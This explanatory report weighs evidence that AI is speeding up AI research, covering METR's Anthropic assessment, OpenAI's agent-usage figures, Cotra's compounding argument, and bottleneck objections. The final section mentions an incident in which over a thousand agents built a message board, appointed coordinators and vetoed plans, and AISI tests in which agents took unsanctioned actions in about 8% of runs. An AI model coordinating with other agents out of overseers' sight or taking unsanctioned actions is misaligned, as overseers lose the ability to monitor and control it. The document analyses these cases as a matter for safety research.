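The most direct evidence about the third step comes from inside AI companies. METR staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data, including scores for unreleased models. They used the company's version of the Epoch index to estimate how fast Anthropic's models had improved since October 2025, compared with March 2024 to October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports the main results.

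| Analysis | Recent pace compared with the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Main estimate for Anthropic's models | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range across other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |

METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, while other causes probably contributed more in late 2025. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the results for public models alone could be explained by one large jump and otherwise no change of pace. The acceleration becomes clear only when the unreleased models are included.

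AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI around twice as fast as a year earlier. This fairly summarizes the headline result, but the measurement covers only well-specified tasks. The figure for all developers is lower. METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier models were scored too low, or because Anthropic tunes its models less to benchmarks than other developers do. In the first case, some of Anthropic's measured acceleration would not be real.

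Outsiders can't check the strongest evidence. METR says in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR also says that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations.

Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that in August Anthropic publicly estimated that AI had made its research less than twice as fast. In a confidential version, which METR read, Anthropic put the speed-up at just under double but said it might be higher. Anthropic treats a doubling as a warning threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that catastrophic risks from its models in July were low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed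 the threshold.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research organisation was running agents for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. The median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day on agents, and researchers were running more experiments each than at any time since OpenAI began counting in January 2025.

These figures measure activity, and OpenAI warns that the overall pace of progress probably won't rise as fast as they do. Its computing capacity also grew, which would have allowed more experiments without help from AI. People still chose the research priorities, and high-level planning made up only a tiny share of what agents wrote. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

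Neither company's evidence separates the effect of groups of agents from the effect of single agents. A researcher who runs four agents on unrelated jobs increases the total number of agent workdays, even though the agents never affect one another. The measurements therefore support the claim that AI speeds up AI research, but they don't show that coordination between agents is responsible.

### Arguments that progress will keep accelerating

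If Anthropic continues to improve its models at twice the earlier rate, progress will still be exponential, but faster. That would not in itself be an intelligence explosion, because the argument for one requires the speed-up to grow, for instance to four times the old rate and then eight.

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra argues that doubling overall progress means speeding up researchers by much more than a factor of two, because part of the progress comes from growth in computing, which has not accelerated. If computing and better algorithms each used to supply half of the progress, algorithms would have to improve three times as fast to double the total (0.5 + 0.5 × 3 = 2). Cotra uses a range of two to three times.

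Researchers also need computing for their experiments. Cotra assumes that labour and experimental computing matter equally, so that

pace of algorithmic progress ∝ √(labour × computing)

With no extra computing, tripling the pace of progress takes nine times as much labour. Ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so AI would have to help more and more just to maintain that pace. Cotra therefore puts the current speed-up of Anthropic's researchers at very roughly ten times. If better models increase that figure, the process could compound, and she writes that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

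Cotra's calculation is very sensitive to its starting point. With METR's figure of 1.4 for all developers, algorithms would need to improve 1.8 times as fast, which requires only about 3.2 times as much labour. Cotra notes that Anthropic staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, close to her estimate. But METR (2026), reviewing an earlier Anthropic report in May, found that a staff survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because people find it hard to answer such questions accurately.

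Mowshowitz also thinks that full recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI without human help, could be less than a year away. He stresses that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) limits this finding to the next year. Anthropic redacted the analysis of particular bottlenecks, so the public can't judge how thoroughly METR looked for them or how close any of them might be.

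### Bottlenecks and the case for slower progress

Any part of research that AI can't speed up could become a bottleneck. A commenter discussing a post by METR researcher Thomas Kwa gives the example of someone who spends half their time coding. If research needs coding and other work in fixed proportions, even instant coding can at most double total output. By the same reasoning, a tenfold speed-up requires AI to take over or speed up at least 90% of the work. However, people can change how they work so that the slow parts matter less. Kwa's own conclusions about Anthropic are disputed within METR.

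Computing may also be a bottleneck. Cotra's formula assumes that extra labour can make up for scarce computing, so 100 times as much labour still gives ten times the pace. If researchers already have more good ideas than they can test, extra labour helps much less. OpenAI calls computing a "gating factor" that may become more important as other bottlenecks disappear. In August, new security rules cut its teams' use of computing for reinforcement learning on Astra models by 59% in a week. Teams working on other models quickly took up about 85% of the freed computing, so computing is probably scarce there.

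Checking results may be the hardest part to automate. Reinforcement learning works best when a program can quickly check whether an answer is right, which it can't do for a choice of research direction. In METR's November update, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Bot Mutiny reports METR's finding that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of training a model, though researchers saw "signs of life".

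In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), Ramez Naam makes a broader case against extrapolating from benchmarks. He compares forecasts with data on how AI performs inside OpenAI and Google. The OpenAI data come from the company's *Research acceleration* (2026), a follow-up published in November. Extrapolating METR's measure gave a time horizon of 26.7 hours at an 80% success rate for the best models on 1 September. Naam calculates that this was 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, which implies real horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes. He also finds that OpenAI's horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than forecast.

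An 80% horizon is a severe test of real work, however, because some requests fail for reasons unrelated to their length. If a fifth of the tasks researchers assign are impossible or badly specified, no model can succeed on more than 80% of them, and its 80% horizon will be close to zero no matter how capable it is. Naam discusses this objection and the possibility that Anthropic is far ahead. A model that succeeds less than 80% of the time can also speed up research if people can quickly spot and correct its failures. Naam's comparison is good evidence that benchmark horizons overstate what agents can do alone at work, but it does not refute METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic has doubled.

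The two sides disagree more about what comes next than about the past year. Progress on well-specified tasks has accelerated, and AI is probably part of the reason. But one measured acceleration can't show whether AI's help is growing faster than the remaining problems are getting harder. If METR repeated its assessment in a year and again found progress at about twice the pace before the acceleration, that would be evidence against an intelligence explosion. Finding three or four times that original pace would be evidence for one, especially if the speedup also appeared on open-ended work.

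### What incidents and trends can each show

An investigated incident can prove that agents are capable of something that capability scores don't reveal. Before July 2026, nobody could have learned from a time-horizon chart that more than a thousand agents would build a message board, appoint coordinators and veto one another's plans. METR tests each agent in separate runs, and the Remote Labor Index, ARC-AGI-3 and the Epoch index also mostly reflect how one system does on its own. These scores could all rise smoothly while groups of agents suddenly became able to do something new.

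An incident is weak evidence of how common the behaviour is, because investigators usually start from the agents that misbehaved. In the AISI tests, unsanctioned actions occurred in about 8% of runs, but the tests covered only a few models in an unusual set-up.

The number of known incidents is also a poor guide to growth. If investigators found twice as many next year, agents might have become more inclined to coordinate, companies might be running twice as many agents, or investigators might have become better at finding incidents. Researchers can measure a trend with much less ambiguity by giving successive models the same tasks, counting failures as well as successes, and comparing the results with a human baseline.

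Capability measurements are therefore weak evidence that agents are secretly coordinating, because a higher benchmark score is about equally likely whether or not they are. Evidence of coordination is also weak support for a singularity. Capable agents might build a message board whether doubling times were shrinking or constant, so the OpenAI incident barely changes the odds of one. The incident does matter for safety during rapid progress, because a company that uses thousands of agents for its research has to know whether they are working together.

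Researchers could combine the two kinds of evidence by measuring a time horizon for groups of agents. They would give successive models the same long, indivisible tasks at equal cost, once with the agents able to communicate and once without. If coordination were driving an intelligence explosion, the advantage of the communicating groups would grow with each generation of models, and their time horizon would take less and less time to double.
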